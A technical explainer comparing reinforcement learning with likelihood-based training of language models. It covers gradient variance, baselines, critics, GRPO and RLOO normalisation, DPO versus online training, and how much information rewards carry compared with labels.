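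A model can have high pass@k without producing varied correct answers. The 1/p factor multiplies the whole update for a prompt, so it cannot change the balance between two correct answers to that prompt. In the three-answer example, exact likelihood training on the model's own correct answers would follow the same path to 95% and 4% as RL, but faster. The factor can, however, keep more prompts solvable. In the experiments, GRPO and RLOO drove pass rates towards 0 or 1, whereas MaxRL kept a broad range.

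*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded rewards. For a reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. TailRL maximises the average log-probability instead, which gives more weight to high thresholds that the model rarely exceeds.

In one of their tests, a model had to draw a box around an object in an image, and its reward was the overlap with the true box. The model chose from a finite set of boxes, so the researchers could calculate the TailRL objective exactly, with no sampling. Training on this exact objective worked about as well as supervised training on the box coordinates, or better. This is less surprising given that the overlap scores of all possible boxes together reveal where the true box is. But TailRL with 16 samples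 per image also beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024, which is hard to explain by gradient noise.

In another test, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to rewrite slow computer programs. The reward was the speed-up for a correct program and zero for an incorrect one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, only 2.1% of attempts were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy, and their average reward settled just below 1. TailRL produced more broken programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. Although GRPO and RLOO are meant to maximize expected reward, they did worse on it because they settled on copying early and stopped producing the rare faster programs they could have learned from.

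Likelihood weighting is not necessarily the right choice in general. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to plain expected reward, and note that log p is a likelihood in the usual sense only when a prompt has a single correct answer. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies weights of the form 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives likelihood. Zheng finds that the best γ depends on how the developer measures success, how easily each prompt's pass rate responds to training, and how noisy the estimate is. Heavy weights on hard prompts can waste effort on problems that barely improve, and they amplify the noise from rare successes.

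### When the right answer is uncertain

The argument that a flexible enough model has the same optimum under both objectives assumes that each answer is definitely right or wrong. Suppose instead that doctors who look at a particular scan call it benign 70% of the time and malignant 30%. A model trained on their labels by maximum likelihood does best by assigning probabilities of 0.7 to "benign" and 0.3 to "malignant". A model that gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with a randomly chosen doctor does best by always saying "benign", for an average reward of 0.7. Answering in the doctors' proportions would average only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The two optima would still differ with more samples or a larger network.

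A different reward can make training stop at the target probabilities. In *SanSi* (2026), a model chooses between listed options, and its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability it gave to the option it chose. The average gradient then points in the direction that most quickly reduces the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. In the scan example, when the model is at 0.7 and 0.3, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for "benign" and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for "malignant", so training stops there.

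In three training runs, this form of RL reached 71.6% to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for a supervised loss. Stated probabilities matched actual accuracy slightly better with RL in all three runs. The strong claim holds well for this reward, which its designers chose so that RL would follow a standard supervised loss on average.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The two KL directions affect diversity differently. *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* calls the supervised direction, KL(data‖policy), mode-covering and the RL direction, KL(policy‖target), mode-seeking. A mode is a cluster of likely answers.

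Suppose there are two good ways to prove a theorem, A and B, and a mixture of them that proves nothing. The target gives A and B probability 0.495 each and the mixture 0.01. A limited model can either specialise in A or spread its probability evenly.

| Policy | Proof A | Garbled mixture | Proof B | KL(target‖policy) | KL(policy‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
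| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The even spread scores better under the supervised direction, because the specialist almost never writes proof B, which makes up nearly half the target. The specialist scores better under the RL direction, because the even spread writes the garbled mixture a third of the time. Neither ranking is better in general, since the specialist suits a user who wants one valid proof and the even spread suits a user who wants to see both methods.

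The choice arises only because the model cannot match the target. If it could, both divergences would be zero at the same policy, so the direction would not affect the optimum. The direction of RL's KL divergence therefore does not fully explain any loss of diversity.

The KL penalty can even protect diversity. In the example with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, suppose the trainer subtracts from the reward 0.25 times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/0.25) and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives 73% and 24% to the correct answers and 3% to the wrong one, so the correct answers keep their original ratio of 3:1. Without the penalty, the ratio had reached 24:1 at 99% accuracy.

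### The same optimum, but different results

Swamy and colleagues identify conditions under which reward-based and likelihood-based training have the same optimum. They study preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the answer a person preferred. A developer can train the policy directly on these pairs, most commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The developer can instead train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use RL to find a policy that scores well.

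The proof assumes that the reward models and policies are equivalent, meaning that every available reward function is the log-probability of some available policy. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward). If the best-fitting reward is log π, then exp(log π) is π, so RL returns the policy that direct training would have found. This holds for any amount of preference data, if each stage of training finds the exact optimum. With a KL penalty towards a starting model, the same equivalence holds for DPO if we also assume that the available policies include the ideal one.

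In experiments, however, online training did better than direct training. Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia models to write summaries, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred them to summaries written by people. Direct and online training used the same preference data, starting model and DPO loss. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. At 1.4 billion parameters, the directly trained model won 49.7% of comparisons and the online-trained model won 56.1%. A second pass of direct training raised the win rate only to 52.2%, but adding online training after the first pass raised it to 59.3%. Noisy gradients cannot explain the gap, since both methods used the same supervised-style loss.

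Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training improved on DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, which suggests that the gain didn't come from extra samples making the optimum easier to find. The gain also doesn't seem to depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data, since online training still improved on DPO when all the preference data came from a single model.

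They favour the explanation that a judge can be easier to learn than a policy, and can then guide the search for one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

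This account predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is as hard as producing. In one test the summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference text. Online training lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while more direct training raised it to 0.358. Both results fit the prediction, but the second is weak evidence for it. A reward model without access to the reference text will score summaries poorly, and almost any theory predicts that training on poor scores will not help.

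If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training is a matter of sample efficiency. Swamy and colleagues expect it to disappear with unlimited preference data, because direct training would then have enough examples to learn the full policy. But in the strong claim RL is the less efficient method, and here it is the more efficient one. It needs many more samples from the model, but these cost much less than human judgements, and it gets more out of each judgement.

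## Baselines, critics and group comparisons as ways to reduce variance

The simplest score-function estimator multiplies each gradient by the whole reward, so it is noisy even when every answer earns about the same reward. RL algorithms reduce this noise in several ways. Under the strong claim, these methods should change only how many samples training needs. Some do only that, but others also change the average gradient, and therefore what the model learns.

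### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline is a number b that the trainer subtracts from the reward, so that the gradient estimate becomes (f(x) − b) ∇log p(x; θ). Because the probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to one, ∇log p averages to zero over outputs sampled from the model. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled output. It can depend on anything fixed before sampling, such as the prompt.

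In the earlier example, x is normal with mean θ = 1 and variance 1, and the reward is x². With a baseline, one sample of the estimate is (1 − b)ε + 2ε² + ε³, and its variance is

(1 − b)² + 6(1 − b) + 23.

The variance of the score-function estimate is 30 with no baseline and 18 when b is the mean reward, 2. The best constant baseline, b = 4, reduces it to 14, while the pathwise estimate has a variance of 4. The best constant is above the mean reward because outputs far from the centre, which have the largest ∇log p and so contribute most of the variance, also tend to earn high rewards.

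Now suppose the model chooses d independent numbers, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and the reward is the sum of their squares. The variance for each parameter is then:

| Estimate | Formula | d = 1 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 30 + 22(d − 1) + 4(d − 1)² | 30 | 41,412 |
| Mean reward as baseline | 18 + 6(d − 1) | 18 | 612 |
| Best constant baseline | 14 + 6(d − 1) | 14 | 608 |
| Pathwise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

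The baseline removes the quadratic growth that Mohamed and colleagues described, but linear growth remains. At d = 100, each parameter's estimate still includes random variation from the other 99 squares, which a constant baseline cannot remove. The score-function estimator with the mean reward as its baseline then needs 153 times as many samples as the pathwise estimator.

The best constant baseline improves on the mean reward by only 4, however large d is. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, looked for larger gains from baselines that depend on the situation. For a single action, their optimal baseline is the average reward weighted by the squared length of ∇log π. In a game where a gambler flips a coin twice, the optimal baseline reduces the variance to zero, so every game gives the exact gradient.

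In practice the optimal baseline was hard to learn. On two standard simulated control tasks, a network trained to estimate it left more variance than one trained to predict future reward. Lower variance also did not reliably speed up learning, so it is an imperfect guide to sample efficiency. In a problem with three actions, Keane and Gao cut the variance roughly tenfold by giving each parameter its own baseline, but training converged no faster.

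### Variance in long episodes

If a language model receives a reward only at the end of its answer, treating each token as a separate action gives the same gradient estimate as treating the whole answer as one action, because both multiply every token's gradient by the same number. Jang (2026) explains this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting his earlier suggestion in a podcast that treating tokens separately gives a higher variance.

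If rewards arrive along the way, treating tokens separately lowers the variance. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the trainer can ignore those rewards when updating that token's probability. Suppose the model in the table chooses its 100 numbers in order and receives each square immediately. If the trainer counts only the rewards from each choice onward and subtracts their expected total, the average variance per parameter falls from 612 to 315. Jang notes that developers rarely benefit from this with language models, because they have no good way to score individual tokens.

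Jang also said that variance grows with the square of the episode's length, which is the worst case under either treatment. The variance of a sum of T terms includes T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of terms, and if most of the covariances are positive, they account for most of the variance in a long answer. But if the reward had nothing to do with the tokens, the covariances would be zero and the variance would grow only in proportion to T.

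### Critics and generalized advantage estimation

A critic can predict the reward more accurately than a constant baseline can. For a language model, it estimates the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. According to Lambert, PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early RL on language models, usually uses a second copy of the language model as the critic. This copy makes a prediction at every token, and the trainer adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

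Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in steps, and the critic predicts its chance of success after each one.

| Point in the answer | Predicted reward | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | |
| "17 × 20 = 340" | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| "17 × 4 = 58" | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Final answer, 398, marked wrong | 0 (actual reward) | −0.1 |

If the trainer uses the critic only as a baseline, the first step has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the model gets a penalty for a correct step because of a later mistake. These penalties average out over many answers. A poor critic adds noise to the training signal without biasing it.

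The trainer can instead use the change in the critic's prediction as the advantage, which gives the first step +0.2. This is called bootstrapping, because it checks one prediction against a later prediction instead of the actual rewards. It removes the noise from later steps, but if the critic is wrong, the average gradient is wrong too. If the critic overrated confident-sounding steps, the model would learn to write them even if they didn't increase the real reward.

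Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two approaches. It adds up the changes from the current step onward and multiplies each later change by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. With no discounting of later rewards, which is normal for language models, the advantage at step t is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

where δ_t is any reward received at the step plus the change in predicted future reward. Setting λ = 1 gives the pure baseline and λ = 0 gives the one-step change. With λ = 0.5, the first step in the example gets 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.025 = −0.125.

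Keane and Gao measured the variance with fixed policies and found that bootstrapping reduced it far more than baselines did. They also found that the bias from bootstrapping can change which solution training reaches. In a small problem with one good and one poor solution, they started training at a point from which the exact gradient leads to the poor one. GAE with λ = 0.2 was much better at avoiding the poor solution than the unbiased methods. The bias helped here, but a critic with different errors could instead lead training towards the poor solution.

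### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Training a critic as large as the language model takes a lot of memory, and Lambert notes that research has not settled how best to train one. The alternative is to sample several answers to each prompt and use their rewards as the baseline.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. The answers are sampled independently, so this baseline does not depend on the answer being scored, and the gradient estimate is unbiased. If two of eight answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 and an incorrect one has 0 − 2/7 = −0.286.

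DeepSeek's GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the answer itself, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. A baseline normally must not depend on the sampled output, but here the dependence is harmless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean always gives (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, where G is the group size. With eight answers the factor is 7/8 for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

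Standard GRPO has other sources of bias. It divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which for these eight answers changes them to 1.73 and −0.58. Like PPO, it usually takes several gradient steps on each batch and stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly but alters the gradient.

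Because RLOO and standard GRPO have no critic, they would give the correct step "17 × 20 = 340" the same penalty as the mistake that followed it.

### Groups with no signal

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. For a pass rate p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 answers per group and a pass rate of 1%, about 85% of groups have no effect because they contain no success. The proportion is the same at a pass rate of 99%, where most groups contain no failure.

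To estimate how common such groups are, Bay and Yearick used a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal. The model had failed every attempt on 4% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt on 7%. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as giving no signal at any group size, but 64 attempts cannot show that, because a problem with a pass rate of 1% would go unsolved in all 64 about half the time.

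Groups whose answers all fail do not bias the gradient, because the rare groups that contain a success make up for them on average. Discarding them can introduce a bias, depending on what replaces them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and draws more prompts until the batch is full. If the new prompts are drawn at random, the average gradient keeps its direction, since the discarded groups contributed nothing to it. But if the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until a group contains both right and wrong answers, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets about 6.7 times its original weight with groups of 16.

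*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler effect. Any group of 16 answers with at least one success has a mean of at least 6.25%, so when the true pass rate is 1%, the baseline is too high in every group that gives a signal. A correct answer then has an average advantage of 0.93 instead of the true 0.99. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased when averaged over all groups. In this example, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the constant factor of 15/16, which a leave-one-out baseline would remove. Their correction, which gives more weight to hard prompts, improved results on five maths benchmarks, but the extra weight may have helped for reasons unrelated to the bias.

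Sampling more answers makes groups without a signal less common, but it cannot help if the exact gradient is close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of its reward approaches zero, even if the average reward is poor. A model that gives almost all its probability to equally bad answers therefore learns very slowly, even with a perfect estimate of the gradient. The supervised gradient need not vanish here, because the supplied answer can be one the model almost never writes.

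Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, using the small and now old models GPT-2 and T5. On a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its average reward during training was 0.48 for RL and only 0.05 for supervised learning. Raising the learning rate or making sampling more random did not solve the problem, but a short round of supervised training did. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. The labels helped by getting the model to produce answers with different rewards, which RL could then compare.

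### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the objective in the way Davis and Recht calculated, although it looks like a way to keep updates at a similar scale. With large groups, it changes the average gradient on a correct answer's logit from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which shifts weight towards the hardest and easiest prompts.

Bay and Yearick derive the exact update for any group size. When rewards are right-or-wrong and advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, the update is σ times the difference between the average ∇log π of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. Without the division, the multiplier is σ². In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, σ is 0.5, so the division doubles the update. With one correct answer, σ is 0.24, so the division makes the update about four times as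 large.

Group size therefore affects the average gradient as well as the noise. At a pass rate of 1%, the division multiplies the average gradient by about four with groups of 16 and by ten with very large groups. Taking more samples per prompt also shifts weight towards the hardest and easiest prompts. In MaxRL, extra samples shift weight towards only the hard ones.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) turns this reweighting into a design method. A developer chooses any smooth function of the pass rate to maximise, then multiplies the leave-one-out advantages by the function's slope at the observed pass rate. The method also works in reverse, to find what an existing reweighting maximises. Some developers multiply GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate to emphasise hard prompts, and the paper shows that this amounts to adding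 a bonus that is largest when the pass rate is 50%. The bonus discourages the model from giving up all its alternative answers.

### Criticism and current practice

The main published criticism comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which calls the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a "question-level difficulty bias". The paper also criticises GRPO for dividing each answer's loss by its length, because this weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers while keeping its accuracy on maths problems. The tests removed both divisions together, and the shorter answers are probably due to the change in length weighting, so the results are little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

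Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. Suppose seven of eight programs run at the same speed and a timing error makes the eighth look slightly faster. The eighth program then gets an advantage of 2.65, whether the error was a second or a millisecond. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) leaves out the division partly for this reason, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose rewards barely vary.

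Lambert, however, points out that removing the division reduces the weight of hard problems that the model solves only occasionally, which may be the ones it can learn most from. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not hurt performance on another. The division also at least doubles every update, which would speed up learning at a given learning rate even without reweighting.

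Several recent training recipes have stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation, though not all have. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, omits the division, discards groups with identical rewards and samples more to fill the batch. *Sample What You Say* (2026) omits the division because it would change the expected update, while *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) keeps it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's and not dividing. Its recipe uses the batch version, which was "marginally better" and applies the same factor to every prompt in the batch.

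Removing both divisions made little difference in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy after 80 steps, and two runs without either division reached 52.9% and 54.4%. Their average gain of about one percentage point is smaller than the difference between those two runs. All the runs were still improving when training stopped, so the experiment could not show whether they would eventually reach different solutions.

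## How much information a reward carries compared with a label

Baselines and critics help a trainer get more out of a set of rewards, but they cannot add information that the rewards lack. A right-or-wrong verdict on a long answer contains very little information. Some researchers have concluded that RL must be inefficient by a factor of thousands or even a million. Yet RL on a pretrained language model often produces large gains after a few hundred updates, so how inefficient it seems depends partly on what one counts.

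### Counting the bits

Information theory measures information by surprise. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. Suppose a question has one correct answer, to which the model gives probability p. A label that supplies this answer carries −log₂ p bits. In RL, the model tries an answer and finds out only whether it was correct. The verdict is "right" with probability p and "wrong" with probability 1 − p, so on average it carries at most

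H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is the entropy of the verdict.

| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from a label | Bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row describes an untrained model that guesses the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The label gives the answer, while the verdict almost always rules out one guess and leaves 99,999. The verdict carries as much information as the label only once the pass rate reaches 0.5, which takes nearly five tenfold increases.

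A verdict can never carry more information than a label on the same question, because anyone who has the label can use it to mark the answer. The last row appears to favour RL only because it compares an average over both verdicts with one particular label, which confirms the answer the model already favoured. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model's 90% confidence is justified. The label then has a 90% chance of confirming the favoured answer, which carries 0.15 bits, and a 10% chance of contradicting it, which carries 3.3 bits. Its average is 0.47 bits, the same as the verdict's.

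The gap in information between labels and rewards grows with the length of the answer, because supervised learning has a label for every token, while a single pass/fail verdict covers the whole answer. If each token of a 1,000-token solution carries about one bit, the solution carries about 1,000 bits and the verdict carries at most one.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt adds limited information. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about the dispute, proves that for questions with a single correct final answer, the verdicts on a group of attempts carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits, where M is the number of different final answers in the group. The verdicts on eight attempts can therefore carry up to 3.2 bits if the final answers all differ, but at most 1 bit if they are all the same.

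### Testing the count with small adapters

Much of the debate followed *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They argued that policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE learn only O(1) bits per episode, an amount that does not grow with the length of the answer or the size of the model.

The proof begins with the model writing an answer. The trainer can compute the gradient of that answer's log-probability before anyone marks it, so the gradient contains no new information about which answers are correct. That information enters only through the advantage, the single number that multiplies the gradient. Multiplying by a number cannot add more information than the number contains, even if the product has billions of components. If the advantage can take B different values, the update therefore carries at most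 log₂ B bits about the reward.

If RL supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called its rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has 8,192.

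Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each. Even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In larger runs with another 8-billion-parameter model, LoRA adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace. But in supervised learning on large datasets, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

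These results are consistent with an estimate of at most one bit per attempt. One of the RL runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so by that estimate it supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would give this adapter room for 6 million bits. That would be enough even if each attempt had supplied ten bits, so the experiment does not test the estimate closely.

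Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a much tighter test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrinking the adapter to 13 trainable numbers, or 208 bits. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised learning on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it to only 83%. The RL run used marks on about 90,000 answers, which could have carried up to 90,000 bits. The finished update needed no more than 208, so the amount of information received in training is a poor guide to how much a model needs.

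Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Consistent with this, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that keeping only a rank-1 part of a full RL update recovered much of the trained model's reasoning ability.

The 13-parameter result has weaknesses as a comparison between RL and supervised learning. In a second set of experiments, the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on these problems, so part of the gain from 76% may depend on how the model was prompted and tested. The worked solutions also came from outside the model, while the RL answers came from the model itself, so the gap could be due to the source of the data as much as to the objective.

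Tiny adapters have not always been enough. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared a dozen kinds of adapter on RL for maths. Rank-1 adapters and other extreme forms of compression limited the model's performance. Standard LoRA at rank 32 raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.5%, compared with 44.9% for full fine-tuning.

Two differences may explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues' main model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Morris and colleagues found that smaller models need larger updates. A LoRA variant called DoRA did better than full fine-tuning in the same tests, at 46.6%, so too few parameters cannot be the whole problem.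 An adapter can have enough capacity to store all the information in the rewards and still be unable to make the right change, or be hard to train.

### The gap per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that next-token training offers at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. RL on long reasoning offers at most one bit per answer, and an answer may be 10,000 tokens long. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an answer may be a million tokens long. By this estimate, the move to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

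Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either method. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board counts as information in next-token training, but learning it is of little use, whereas the information in a reward is nearly always relevant to the task being trained.

Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite the information gap because it builds deep skill in the areas developers choose to train on, while the model loses breadth elsewhere. The main precedent is DeepMind's early game-playing agents, which became superhuman at single games but usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another. This is weak evidence about language models, because those agents started from scratch, while a language model starts RL with broad knowledge from pretraining.

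Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* looks at performance instead of information. It uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Even if Ord's ratio is right, the cause may not be how little information rewards carry, since returns would also slow if the remaining problems were harder.

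### Why so few bits can go so far

RL on language models can produce visible gains within tens of updates, whereas it would hardly work if the bit count determined the speed of learning. Critics of the bit count also point out that training a model on every token of its own correct answers often works less well than RL, even though those tokens seem to supply thousands of times more information than the verdicts RL uses.

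The critics argue that next-token training supplies many bits about the wrong objective. Most tokens in a solution have little to do with whether it succeeds, so learning to predict them obscures the useful part of the signal. RL supplies few bits, but all of them concern success. Morris and colleagues similarly hypothesize that, over repeated sampling, features that help the model succeed correlate with high reward, while irrelevant features do not and so cancel out. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a supervised model has to fit all of it, including the writer's habits of phrasing.

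This is a plausible account of training on human text, but it does not fit the second puzzle well. The trainer finds a model's correct answers by marking its samples, so those answers contain no information about what is correct beyond the verdicts themselves. *sft v rl* calculates that, at a pass rate of 1%, each correct answer carries 6.6 bits but takes 100 attempts to find, or 0.066 bits per attempt. The full set of verdicts carries 0.081 bits per attempt because it also includes the failures. The bit count therefore gives no reason to expect training on a model's own successes to beat RL.

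Irrelevant tokens do not distinguish the two methods either. Davis and Recht show that, for a single prompt, training on correct answers newly sampled from the model updates it in the same average direction as RL, so irrelevant tokens average out in both. They still add noise in any finite batch, but REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline has the same noise.

A baseline lets training use the failed attempts as well as the successes. Suppose half of the model's answers begin with "First" and half with "Let's see", and the choice has no effect on correctness. If most of the correct answers in a batch begin with "First", training only on successes makes that opening more common. With a baseline, wrong answers that begin with "First" make it less common. For the logit of "First", subtracting the pass rate p from the reward reduces the variance from p/4 to p(1 − p)/4 per attempt. This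 cuts the variance tenfold at a pass rate of 90%, but by only 1% at a pass rate of 1%. The baseline therefore improves sample efficiency most on prompts the model already usually answers correctly.

The critics' explanation works better when training reuses old answers. If a trainer makes several passes over a fixed file, the answers in it are no longer samples from the current model, so their irrelevant details stop averaging out and the model keeps learning them.

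Experiments fit this distinction fairly well. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles that involve filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers to get a single result. One version learned from its own correct answers, all sampled before training began. Another learned with GRPO, which sampled new answers for each of 300 updates. Each method used 19,200 attempts at 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty, marked by the same program. GRPO scored 9.2 percentage points higher on new puzzles, even though Chaudhry had tuned only the supervised method's settings.

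Chaudhry also tried 73 puzzles that the original model sometimes solved. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than the supervised model on these, and refreshing the supervised model's answers three times reduced the gap by 3.2 points.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, had the model generate new answers throughout training and found almost no gap between GRPO and training only on the successful answers. On three maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% with GRPO and 56.1% with the success-only method, which limited the size of each update. The success-only method learned faster at first, but GRPO overtook it as the model's answers became less varied. A smaller Llama model scored 28.4% with GRPO and 27.6% with the success-only method.

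The two studies suggest, but do not prove, that old samples account for much of the difference. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used no more than 100. Chaudhry's two methods also weighted the puzzles differently. In the mixed set, the 34 hardest puzzles supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for supervised training, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives hard puzzles extra weight. This may matter a great deal, because about 85% of GRPO's improvement over the original model came from hard test puzzles. Early in training, using failures to cancel noise should help least on these puzzles.

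A cleaner experiment would draw fresh answers for every update, give each prompt the same weight under both methods and tune both learning rates. The methods would then differ only in whether failed answers affected the update. If irrelevant tokens cause the gap, it should shrink as the number of attempts per prompt increases, and it should be widest on prompts the model usually solves. A gap that remained even with very large batches would need another cause.

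### Rewards that carry more than one bit

The limit of one bit per episode comes from giving a single verdict at the end, as the AI researcher Susan Zhang pointed out in reply to Schulman. *sft v rl* proves a version of this claim, in which an episode can carry up to T bits if each of its T tokens gets its own right-or-wrong verdict. Thinking Machines had already said that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. For example, an RL method that trains the model to predict what it will observe could learn from every observation.

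A reward can carry as much information as a label when each choice has only two options. Suppose the correct answer is a string of zeros and ones, and the trainer marks each digit of the model's answer right or wrong. If a 0 is marked wrong, the correct digit must be 1, so the marks reveal the whole answer, just as a label would. With 100,000 possible tokens, marking one wrong rules out only that token, so a label is far more informative.

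The practical benefit of marking each step is less clear. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies training a verifier to check long chains of reasoning. A verifier trained only on whether the final answer was right has to infer which step went wrong. The paper derives a ratio between the number of examples this takes and the number needed when every step is marked, and the ratio grows as n/ln n for a chain of n steps. By this ratio, marking every step requires about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

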